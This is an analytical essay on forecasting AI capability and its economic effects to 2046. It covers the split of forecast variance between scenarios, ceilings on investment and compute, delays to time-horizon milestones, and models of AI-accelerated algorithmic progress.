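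The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does years of research in months or days. A capability counts only if AI provides it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios don't specify how widely people use these capabilities.

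The table shows the economists' average probability for each scenario and their median forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), averaged over the five years before each date.

| Economists' forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| GDP growth to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth to 2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

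For some outcomes, Karger and colleagues also asked for 10th and 90th percentiles, but only for the rapid scenario and for the forecast with all things considered. They therefore combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one and worked out the mean and variance it must have for each person's answers to fit together. They then pooled everyone's forecasts and divided the variance twice, by scenario and by forecaster:

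V[Y] = E[V(Y|R,I)] + E[V(E[Y|R,I]|R)] + E[V(E[Y|R]|I)] + V[E(E[Y|R]|I)]

R is the scenario, either rapid or not, and I is a forecaster drawn at random. The four terms are, in order, each forecaster's own uncertainty within a scenario, disagreement between forecasters within a scenario, each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will occur, and disagreement between forecasters about how likely each scenario is.

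The paper illustrates this with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and expects growth of 8 per cent with it and 2 per cent without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects 6 per cent with it and 2.4 per cent without it. Both forecasters' growth estimates have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise.

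The pooled probability of rapid progress is 25 per cent. Forecaster A contributes four fifths of that probability, so the pooled mean in the rapid scenario, 7.6 per cent, is close to A's. Without rapid progress, the pooled mean is 2.24 per cent. The two means differ by 5.36 percentage points, so the between-scenario variance is 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36², or 5.39, which is 89 per cent of the total variance of 6.05.

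The real survey answers are very different from the illustration. The next table compares the illustration with two survey results, one for economists and AI experts together and one for AI experts alone. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Source of variance | Two invented forecasters | GDP growth, 2050, economists and AI experts | Labour force participation, 2050, AI experts |
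|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 8% | 69% | 34% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3% | 26% | 62% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement about the scenario's odds | 11% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

For GDP growth in 2050, only 4.6 per cent of the variance lies between scenarios. Results are similar for the other four outcomes whose variance was split this way: unemployment, median household income, the share of wealth held by the richest tenth and labour force participation. For economists, the between-scenario share of each is at most about 6 per cent in both 2030 and 2050.

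### Why so little of the variance lies between scenarios

For GDP growth in 2030, the economists' medians imply a gap of about one percentage point between the rapid scenario and the other two combined. The standard deviation is 1.98 points within the rapid scenario and 1.36 within the combined one. With those numbers, the between-scenario share stays below about 8 per cent whatever the probability of the rapid scenario, so that scenario's low probability does not explain why the share is small. The scenarios overlap so much that learning which one will occur would reduce uncertainty about growth only slightly.

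Combining slow and moderate progress hides only a little of the difference between scenarios. If we treat the three scenarios separately and use the economists' medians instead of their means, the between-scenario share for growth in 2030 rises from about 5 to about 8.5 per cent.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists give several reasons for expecting AI to have a limited effect on growth. Some point out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mention shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars, or note that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. All of these would weaken the link between what AI can do and how fast the economy grows. Some, such as trade wars, also add uncertainty in every scenario.

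A quantity may not be robust even if the between-scenario share of its variance is small. The median economist expects growth of 3.5 per cent in 2050 with rapid progress and 2.5 per cent all things considered. Karger and colleagues calculate that this difference would make the American economy 25 per cent larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. That is a large difference for anyone planning a pension system, and it accounts for a small share of the variance only because the spread within each scenario is larger still. Readers need the conditional forecasts as well as the share to judge robustness.

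Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreement over AI and the economy is mostly about how fast AI will progress. Karger and colleagues conclude from their division of the variance that it is mostly about AI's economic effects. In economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 16.1 per cent of the variance, while disagreement about the odds of the scenarios accounts for only 0.3 per cent.

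The economists still disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them give the slow scenario a probability below 17 per cent, and another quarter give it more than 60 per cent. For the rapid scenario, the corresponding figures are 6.7 and 20 per cent. But if rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 per cent raises expected growth by about 0.13 points, so large disagreements about AI lead to only small differences in GDP forecasts. The formula also counts some disagreement about the importance of AI as disagreement within scenarios, such as the difference in the invented example between forecaster A, who thinks rapid progress adds 6 points to growth, and forecaster B, who thinks it adds 3.6.

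A second survey suggests that opinions about the scenarios' odds are less stable than opinions about their effects. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of a fixed group of experts, used a shortened version of the same questions in February and early March 2026. Its 54 economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the main survey. Their median forecast of growth in 2030 if progress is rapid was 3.0 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent in the main survey. These economists were a different group and answered later on average, so the higher probability could reflect either who was asked or a real change of mind. In both cases, updating only the odds would have preserved most of the information in the conditional forecasts.

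### Labour force participation among AI experts

In most of the results, each forecaster's own uncertainty is larger than the disagreement between forecasters. The clearest exception is the AI experts' forecast of labour force participation in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios makes up 62 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 per cent for economists. The between-scenario share is about 4 per cent in both groups, so within each scenario the AI experts are individually more confident than the economists, or further from one another.

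The experts' differences over what happens after slow or moderate progress account for 52 per cent of the total variance, and their differences over the rapid scenario account for only 10 per cent. This is odd if the experts disagree only about economics, since one would expect them to differ most about the effects of very powerful AI.

The low probability of the rapid scenario is part of the answer, because it gives that scenario's variance less weight. The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. Two experts might both expect moderate progress until then, but one might expect AI to surpass humans at nearly everything by 2040 and the other might expect it to level off. They would give very different figures for employment in 2050, and the division would count this as disagreement within a scenario. Some of the disagreement that Karger and colleagues attribute to economic effects in 2050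 could therefore be about AI progress between 2030 and 2050. Their claim is better supported for 2030, when the scenarios and the economic forecasts refer to about the same date.

Each scenario covers both cognitive work and robotics, so two people who choose the same one can have different mixtures of progress in mind. They can also differ about how far beyond the threshold for rapid progress AI will go. The paper argues that these differences have a small effect, because most of those who departed from the descriptions expected faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

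### Dropped answers and fitted curves

The analysis excluded some answers because they were mathematically inconsistent. Suppose someone's overall forecast has a standard deviation of 1 point, and so a variance of 1. She gives rapid progress a 30 per cent chance, and her forecast for that scenario has a standard deviation of 2 points. That scenario alone contributes 0.3 × 2², or 1.2, to the overall variance. Variance cannot be negative, so the other scenarios cannot bring the total back down to 1.

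For GDP growth in 2050, this removed 16 per cent of economists' answers, 13 per cent of AI experts' and 41 per cent of the general public's. For labour force participation in 2050, it removed 24 per cent of AI experts' answers. (The main text of the paper gives a range of 11 to 21 per cent for economists across all questions, while the detailed figures run from 6 to 16 per cent.)

These losses are not random, because an answer fails the test when the rapid scenario is too likely, too uncertain or too far from the overall mean to be consistent with the overall forecast. The people removed are likely to include many who thought AI progress matters a great deal but gave too narrow an overall range. Leaving them out probably lowers the between-scenario share, though some may have answered carelessly.

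The analysis also required turning three percentiles into a full distribution. For labour force participation, the paper uses a beta distribution, which stays between fixed limits. For GDP growth, it uses a normal distribution, which is symmetric, although the forecasts are not. The median economist's range for growth in 2050 with rapid progress runs from 1.0 to 7.0 per cent around a central value of 3.5, so it extends further above the centre than below it. AI experts' ranges are also skewed upwards.

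The variance calculation caps growth at 10 per cent a year so that a few extreme forecasts do not dominate. But at least a quarter of AI experts put their central forecast for 2050 under rapid progress at 10 per cent or higher. The cap compresses the forecasts of those who expect AI to transform the economy, which removes some of the gap between scenarios. It also reduces the spread within the rapid scenario, so its net effect on the share of variance between scenarios is unclear.

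### The missing division of a capability forecast

All of these figures divide the uncertainty in forecasts of economic outcomes. Because the scenarios are defined by what AI can do in 2030, they cannot show what capability depends on, and neither can the OECD's. The 4.6 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how much capability in 2046 depends on investment or policy.

A limited search of papers from 2025 onwards found no capability forecast that divides its uncertainty by scenario. The closest was METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which divides uncertainty in a different way. It extrapolates the date at which AI will have a time horizon of one month, or about 167 working hours, on software tasks, and varies the sample of tasks, the runs, the set of models and several choices of method. Its central estimate is mid-2029, with an 80 per cent interval about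 two years wide.

That interval covers uncertainty within only one scenario, in which the trend continues. The researchers say that most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and doubt about whether the tasks represent real work, neither of which the interval includes. The trend has since changed. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026, a doubling time of four months gives 167 hours around mid-2027, about a year before a two-year interval centred on mid-2029 would begin.

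A survey could fill the gap with only modest changes to the method. Forecasters would give the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of some capability in 2046 under each of several scenarios for spending or law, along with a probability for each scenario. Sarma and colleagues recommend questions of this type for another reason, arguing that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because they cannot tell from a bare probability whether their own decisions would change it. If forecasters gave percentiles for every scenario, and not only the most extreme one, analysts would not have to infer the rest or discard answers that do not fit.

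Modellers can also divide the uncertainty using a simulation, by fixing one input and measuring how much the variance falls. Sobol indices are based on this idea. Whatever the method, the between-scenario share could be much larger for capability than for GDP. Investment and compute limits affect AI development directly, but their effect on economic growth also depends on businesses adopting AI, which takes years.

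## Investment and the growth of compute

Training larger models requires more compute, so a twenty-year forecast needs an assumption about how long spending can keep growing. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up the capital spending, including data centres and chips, that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have announced. The four companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026. In the third quarter they spent 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

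### The ceiling on spending

World output is about $100 trillion a year. If the four companies' spending kept growing 84 per cent a year while the world economy grew 3 per cent, it would equal world output in about eight and a half years. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, a rise of about 37 per cent. At that rate, their spending would still overtake world output around 2043.

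Any plausible ceiling on spending also limits its average growth. Suppose AI can absorb at most a tenth of world output, about fourteen times the four companies' present share. If the world economy grows 3 per cent a year, a tenth of output in 2046 would be about $18 trillion, or 25 times what the four companies spend now. Spending could then grow by at most 17 per cent a year on average. The exact ceiling matters little, since doubling it to a fifth of world output raises the average only to about 22 per cent.

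Finance could slow spending long before then. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and puts the five companies' spending for 2026 at up to $828 billion. In the third quarter, all but Microsoft spent more on capital goods than their operations brought in. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors worried about this spending.

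Companies can borrow to cover the gap. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. But lenders expect repayment, so later spending will depend increasingly on revenue from AI systems.

### Faster economic growth as a way out

These calculations assume ordinary economic growth. If AI made the economy grow much faster, spending could keep rising quickly without taking an ever larger share of output. *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, simulates this possibility. In the simulation, investment pays for computing hardware and research into better chips and methods. The resulting effective compute lets AI systems take over more of the tasks that people do, which raises output, and some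 of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

The accompanying paper, *GATE* (2025), describes the stock of computing hardware, Q, with this equation:

dQ/dt = I × H − δ × Q

Here I is investment in new hardware after subtracting the extra costs of expanding quickly, H is the compute a dollar buys, and δ is the share of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, about 30 per cent. Because of this depreciation, the stock eventually grows only as fast as H if the budget is constant. The extra costs rise steeply with the speed of expansion, since a chip factory alone takes around two years to build. Usable compute also levels off near a limit that represents the heat the Earth can safely absorb.

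GATE then converts effective compute into automation. Above a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates an equal share of tasks, until AI can do all of them. If full automation required 10,000 times as much effective compute as the threshold, for instance, each tenfold increase would automate a quarter of the tasks people still did at the start. Epoch AI assumes that enough compute and innovation will eventually automate any task.

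In the model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. A user defines a scenario by choosing, for example, how much compute full automation requires or whether the law caps training runs. The simulation then calculates spending, so investment is a result of the model rather than part of the scenario. This avoids the circularity of a high-spending scenario that already assumes capable AI.

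In a simulation reported by Epoch AI, investment in compute may exceed 10 per cent of world output, and economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its usual 3 per cent. Even under conservative assumptions, the simulated economy acquires enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. This is one of the few published results that extend to the mid-2040s, but it describes what an ideal planner would do.

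In the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about thirty times what the five companies plan to spend in 2026. Potlogea and Ho call the model's default forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. To make the simulation more realistic, they assumed both that developers capture only part of the value of their research and that investors doubt how much AI can automate. This reduced initial AI investment from 24 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, which is still far above the real figure.

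Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main reason for the gap, and treat it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It could equally mean that investors see obstacles missing from the model. GATE has no shortage of training data, no explicit limit on electricity supply and no competition between firms, and its digital workers can do physical jobs without robots. However, the faster growth doesn't depend on the extreme investment figures alone. With both changes, and with workers unable to move to other tasks when AI replaces them, world output in the model still grows 12 per cent a year once AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks.

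Spending growth must slow even in a GATE boom. Once AI takes a stable share of output, spending can grow only as fast as output does. At the top of Epoch AI's range, spending growth would be 60 per cent a year, less than the 84 per cent seen in the third quarter of 2026.

### Chips, power and data

Physical limits may slow the growth of compute sooner than financial ones. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, finds that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI expects this growth to continue until 2030, when the largest models would use about 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models of 2025. It identifies challenges in the supply of chips, power and data, but none that clearly prevents this growth, and it considers investment the largest uncertainty.

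The same trends can't continue until 2046. The world's installed AI computing capacity grows about 2.3-fold a year, more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. A leading run uses about 2.5 per cent of that capacity while it lasts. At these rates, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after about five to seven years. Developers could train for longer instead, but runs seem to have settled at about two months. A developer that takes much longer risks falling behind a rival that starts later with better chips and methods.

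The power that a leading training run needs grows 2.1-fold a year and would reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030. If it kept growing at that rate, then before the end of 2038 one run would consume as much electricity as Epoch AI projects for the whole world in 2030. Developers can make it easier to reach 10 gigawatts by spreading a run over several data centres, or by generating their own power from gas or from solar panels and batteries, but these measures don't change the calculation for 2038 much.

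Data is different because money can't simply buy more of what people have already written. Training datasets for language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, and developers could use up all public human text before 2030. Images, video and audio might increase the supply tenfold, enough for a little over two more years of growth at that rate. After that, developers would depend heavily on synthetic data, the text and solutions that AI models generate. Synthetic data is easiest to produce where software can check the answers, as in programming, so a shortage of human data could slow progress in some skills much more than in others.

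Better chips ease the limits that spending and power put on compute. Performance per dollar has risen about 1.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis that finds room for at least a 50-fold further improvement in hardware. At the current rate, a 50-fold improvement would take about fifteen years, so extending the trend to 2046 requires more than the minimum this analysis found.

Recent company results show little sign of an immediate slowdown. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion, only about 3 per cent of its budget, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet has $924 billion in future purchase commitments. Forecasts of compute growth over the next year or two are therefore much safer than forecasts for the 2030s.

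### From compute to the time horizon

A slowdown in compute matters for capability only to the extent that capability depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule for this. They first assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C. If g stands for a growth rate and Y for the time horizon, then

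g_Y = ε × (g_C + g_A)

The number ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute increases by 1 per cent and methods stay the same.

They then take the standard research equation, but let research input E consist only of the compute that developers use for experiments. Researchers' labour has no effect. The growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β, can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which means that λ × g_E = β × g_A. In the long run, therefore,

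g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that A gets halfway to this steady rate within months, because compute is growing so fast. They also assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a developer's total research compute, so that both grow at the same rate, g. Substituting into the first equation gives

g_Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and total research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. With λ/β fixed, ε must have been constant too. If ε stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

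The paper's estimates are about 0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if methods stay the same. If compute for experiments also rises tenfold, methods eventually improve and the horizon becomes about 7.7 times as long in total. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of compute's effect on the horizon comes from training itself and the rest from research.

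### The test on two model families

If ε is constant, a graph of log time horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for models that share the same methods, with the same slope for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with models of several sizes from each of two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They mostly estimated the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

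A single slope explained most of the variation within the groups of 30 data points, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained Llama models of very different sizes on the same amount of data. The small models had far more data than is efficient for their size, so they used more compute than their performance required, which makes the lower part of the line too steep. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

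They don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families and some flattening remains. The test also covers only half of the argument. It compares models that use the same methods, so it can't show whether more compute for experiments produces better methods at the rate the equation assumes.

### The projected delay

To turn the rule into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 and its own spending forecasts up to 2030, as The Information reported them. On these figures, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assume that after 2030 it keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. The time horizon at 50 per cent reliability then reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80 per cent reliability, it reaches one month seven years later than on the old trend.

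The delay is longer at 80 per cent because that horizon is always shorter than the one at 50 per cent, so it is further from the milestone when the slowdown begins. If the old trend puts a milestone n years after the start of the slowdown, and growth falls to a fraction k of its old rate, the milestone takes n/k years instead, a delay of n × (1/k − 1). If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives in 2030, and one due in 2037 arrives in 2046.

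The length of the delay depends on whether ε stays constant. If ε falls as compute grows, which fits the data slightly better, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon is seven years instead of two. The investment path is the same in both cases, so the five-year difference is within-scenario uncertainty.

Adding researchers' labour changes the result much less. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

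### Faster progress without faster compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues state that the model leaves out runaway software progress, in which AI systems keep improving their own methods without needing more hardware. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE effectively excludes it too. The two models therefore don't provide independent evidence that progress needs ever more compute, since both largely assume it.

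The forecasts also rely on data from one company, but a slowdown at OpenAI would delay the best available model only if its competitors slowed down too. They reflect OpenAI's plans in 2025, and large companies have revised their spending plans several times since. At the start of 2026, for example, Alphabet expected to spend $175–185 billion that year, and it now expects to spend $195–205 billion.

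The more serious difficulty is that growth in the time horizon has sped up. The paper assumes a constant doubling time of about seven months, but METR's data since 2024 point to about four, which is 1.75 times as fast. If the horizon's growth were strictly proportional to compute growth on a logarithmic scale, compute growth should have risen by the same factor, from four- to fivefold a year to 11- to 17-fold.

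The available figures show no such acceleration in compute. In the paper's own data, OpenAI's research compute grew at a roughly constant exponential rate through 2025, well after the time horizon began to grow faster. Fitzgerald's figures imply that spending by the four large companies grew about 1.7-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. If each dollar bought 1.3 times as much compute every year, their compute purchases grew only about 2.2-fold a year. A single developer can expand faster than this by taking a larger share of the chips, so some acceleration is possible, but elevenfold growth would require an enormous increase in that share.

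The more likely explanations for the acceleration are that methods improved faster than would be expected from compute for experiments alone, or that each increase in effective compute now lengthens the horizon by more than it used to. Strict proportionality fails in both cases, but more compute would still help, so a slowdown in compute growth should still make progress slower than it would otherwise be. Some of the acceleration could also come from how METR measures the horizon.

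The faster trend would also eliminate the paper's best-known delay, of four years, because the horizon would reach one month in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins.

### Three investment paths to 2046

The table below extends these results to twenty years. In the first path, spending stays at its 2026 level. In the other two, it reaches a tenth of world output by 2046, with the economy growing 3 per cent a year in one and 20 per cent in the other. In all three, the performance per dollar of chips improves 1.3-fold a year, and the largest training run expands from 2.5 per cent of the world's AI capacity to all of it. Growth is spread evenly over the period. The dates in the table assume a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 that grows at the same rate as compute, as it roughly did in Whitfill and colleagues' data for OpenAI.

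| Investment path | Spending growth per year | Growth of largest training run per year | One-month horizon | Forty-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending stays flat | 0% | 1.6-fold | 2031 | 2045 |
| A tenth of output, economy grows 3% | 17% | 1.8-fold | 2030 | 2040 |
| A tenth of output, economy grows 20% | 37% | 2.1-fold | 2029 | 2037 |

In every path, training compute grows far more slowly than the four- to fivefold a year seen since 2010. Even if the economy grew 60 per cent a year for all twenty years, the largest training run would grow only about 2.9-fold a year. Fourfold growth in the third path would require chips to improve about 2.4-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold. The forecast that compute growth will slow before 2046 is therefore robust to the investment path, though the slowdown could begin in 2028 or well into the 2030s.

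The finding that later milestones are delayed more than earlier ones is also robust, provided that slower compute growth does slow the growth of the time horizon. The choice of path moves the date of the one-month horizon by about two years and that of the forty-year horizon by about eight. The dates themselves are not robust, because spending is growing much faster now than any of these averages and ε could fall. The early milestones would probably arrive sooner than the table shows, and a falling ε could delay the later ones by many years on the same path.

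## Algorithmic progress and the feedback from AI to AI research

If compute growth slows before 2046, forecasts of AI capability will depend more on algorithmic efficiency (A). Published estimates of how fast A grows range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, partly because they measure different things. Growth in A could also speed up sharply once AI systems do most of the research.

### What the estimates measure

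Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* puts the improvement at about threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a similar result from an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That analysis covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, so it missed improvements in later stages.

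Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, find about sixfold. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then related each model's capability, M, to its training compute, C:

M = k × ln C + b

Here k is the gain in capability for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. Estimates of k from three families of Meta's Llama models averaged 0.168. These families were used because the models in each differ in size but share the same methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To match one year of that gain through compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute.

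The range is 1 to 50, mainly because k is so uncertain. The first two Llama families imply fivefold and fourfold improvements a year, and Llama 3.1 implies about twentyfold. When k is lower, compute explains less of the observed progress, and the calculation attributes the rest to methods. The result therefore depends on how much twelve models from one company improve with compute.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year, a measure called catch-up progress. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author found the least compute that any model had used to reach that score by each date, and fitted a line. The median across the scores is 16-fold a year. A mean with subjective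 weights is 57-fold, which the author rounds to 60.

Individual models can distort these lines badly. At one capability level, compute requirements appear to fall 30,000-fold a year. According to the full version of the post, that line begins with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, although methods did not improve that much in a week. When the author excluded Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

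Followers can also train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, but the leader has to build the stronger model first. The catch-up rate is therefore useful for forecasting how fast a capability spreads, while Ho and colleagues' estimate is better suited to forecasting the best model. Even that estimate may not measure the discovery of new algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the improvement might come from better training data, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

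### When the feedback accelerates progress

The standard research equation makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is research input. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that better methods make them cheaper to run as well as to train. Doubling A then doubles the research those chips can do, so E is proportional to A. Substituting A for E and dividing by A gives

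growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ exceeds β, the growth rate rises as A rises, even without more chips or people. If λ is smaller than β, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the supply of AI researchers, and the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, growth stays exponential.

In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling of A is assumed to take six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−λ) times as long as the one before.

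| λ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Twenty doublings take | Doublings in twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 50 years | 14 |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 21 years | 19.5 |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years | 40 |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 5.6 years | Infinitely many after 7.5 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.6 years | Infinitely many after 3.9 years |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so in the last two rows the equation must break down before the date shown, when progress meets some limit that the equation leaves out. A λ above 1 is unusual, since it means researchers make each other more productive instead of duplicating work. A β below 1 is a more likely reason for λ to exceed β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is the same as in the last row, but the difference is only 0.1, so the modelled quantity becomes infinite after 7.5 years.

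A modest change in λ thus splits the twenty-year forecast into two groups. Suppose a forecaster gives λ = 0.8 and λ = 1.2 equal odds and thinks that some physical limit would stop the fast case at 40 doublings. Her mean forecast for 2046 is 27 doublings, with a standard deviation of 13, although she considers 27 almost impossible. A separate forecast for each case, with its probability, would be more informative. Intermediate results occur only for a narrow range of λ. With β = 1, the forecast reaches infinity within twenty years for any λ above about 1.04.

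### Evidence on the parameters

When growth is steady, A grows λ/β times as fast as research input, so researchers can estimate the ratio by dividing A's growth rate by that of research input. Tadepalli reports that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. If staff are the only research input, λ/β exceeds 1 whenever methods improve more than 2.4-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report*'s range of twofold to sixfold a year implies ratios from 0.8 to 2.1.

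Other estimates are just as close to the dividing line. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Whitfill and colleagues, who count compute for experiments as the research input, estimate 0.95, slightly below the line.

The value of 1.2 comes from Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who give it a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They simulated the feedback in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* for the research organisation Forethought. They estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that the acceleration would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

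All of these ratios treat research as a single quantity, so that enough copies of a mediocre AI system can replace an excellent researcher. Tadepalli drops this assumption and divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do at first. Better methods let AI systems do more work per chip on the tasks they can already perform, and also let them perform more of the tasks. Progress accelerates only if both effects are strong enough. If AI systems only become more efficient, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research, and if they only take on new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work.

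Tadepalli measures the second effect by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above the required 1. The ratio for efficiency is only 1.07, because the compute needed to run models at a fixed performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year while research staff grow by a factor of 2.4.

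Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the published ranges, and progress accelerated in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli says this is not a 49 per cent probability of acceleration, since the ranges were chosen to span the evidence and the data are poor. The sources of the uncertainty are more useful to a forecaster. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether progress accelerates, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. The efficiency estimates that Tadepalli pools range from growth of about 9 per cent a year to a 3.2-fold increase a year.

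### How strong the feedback is now

People still do much of the research, so the present strength of the feedback depends on how much AI helps them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) express this strength as the product of three factors. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1.

- The ratio λ/β is about 1, because both research input and algorithmic efficiency have roughly tripled each year.
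- Capability rises by about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute.
- The rise in research productivity for each point of capability is the factor they know least about.

The third factor would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

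Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Studies in early 2025 had found no clear benefit, and the best Claude model has gained 16 points since then, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9 per cent per point. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but also that the gain per point has been rising, so the threshold could still be reached. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

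Feedback below the threshold would still speed up progress. At 9 per cent per point, a 1 per cent improvement in methods leads to about 0.56 per cent more, which leads to a further 0.3 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. If the feedback stayed at that strength, methods would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as they would with the same people and computers but no AI assistance.

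Most of the evidence on AI's contribution comes from the laboratories themselves. Cunningham and colleagues relay several such self-reported figures:

- In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the code merged per engineer per day rises about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models.
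- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

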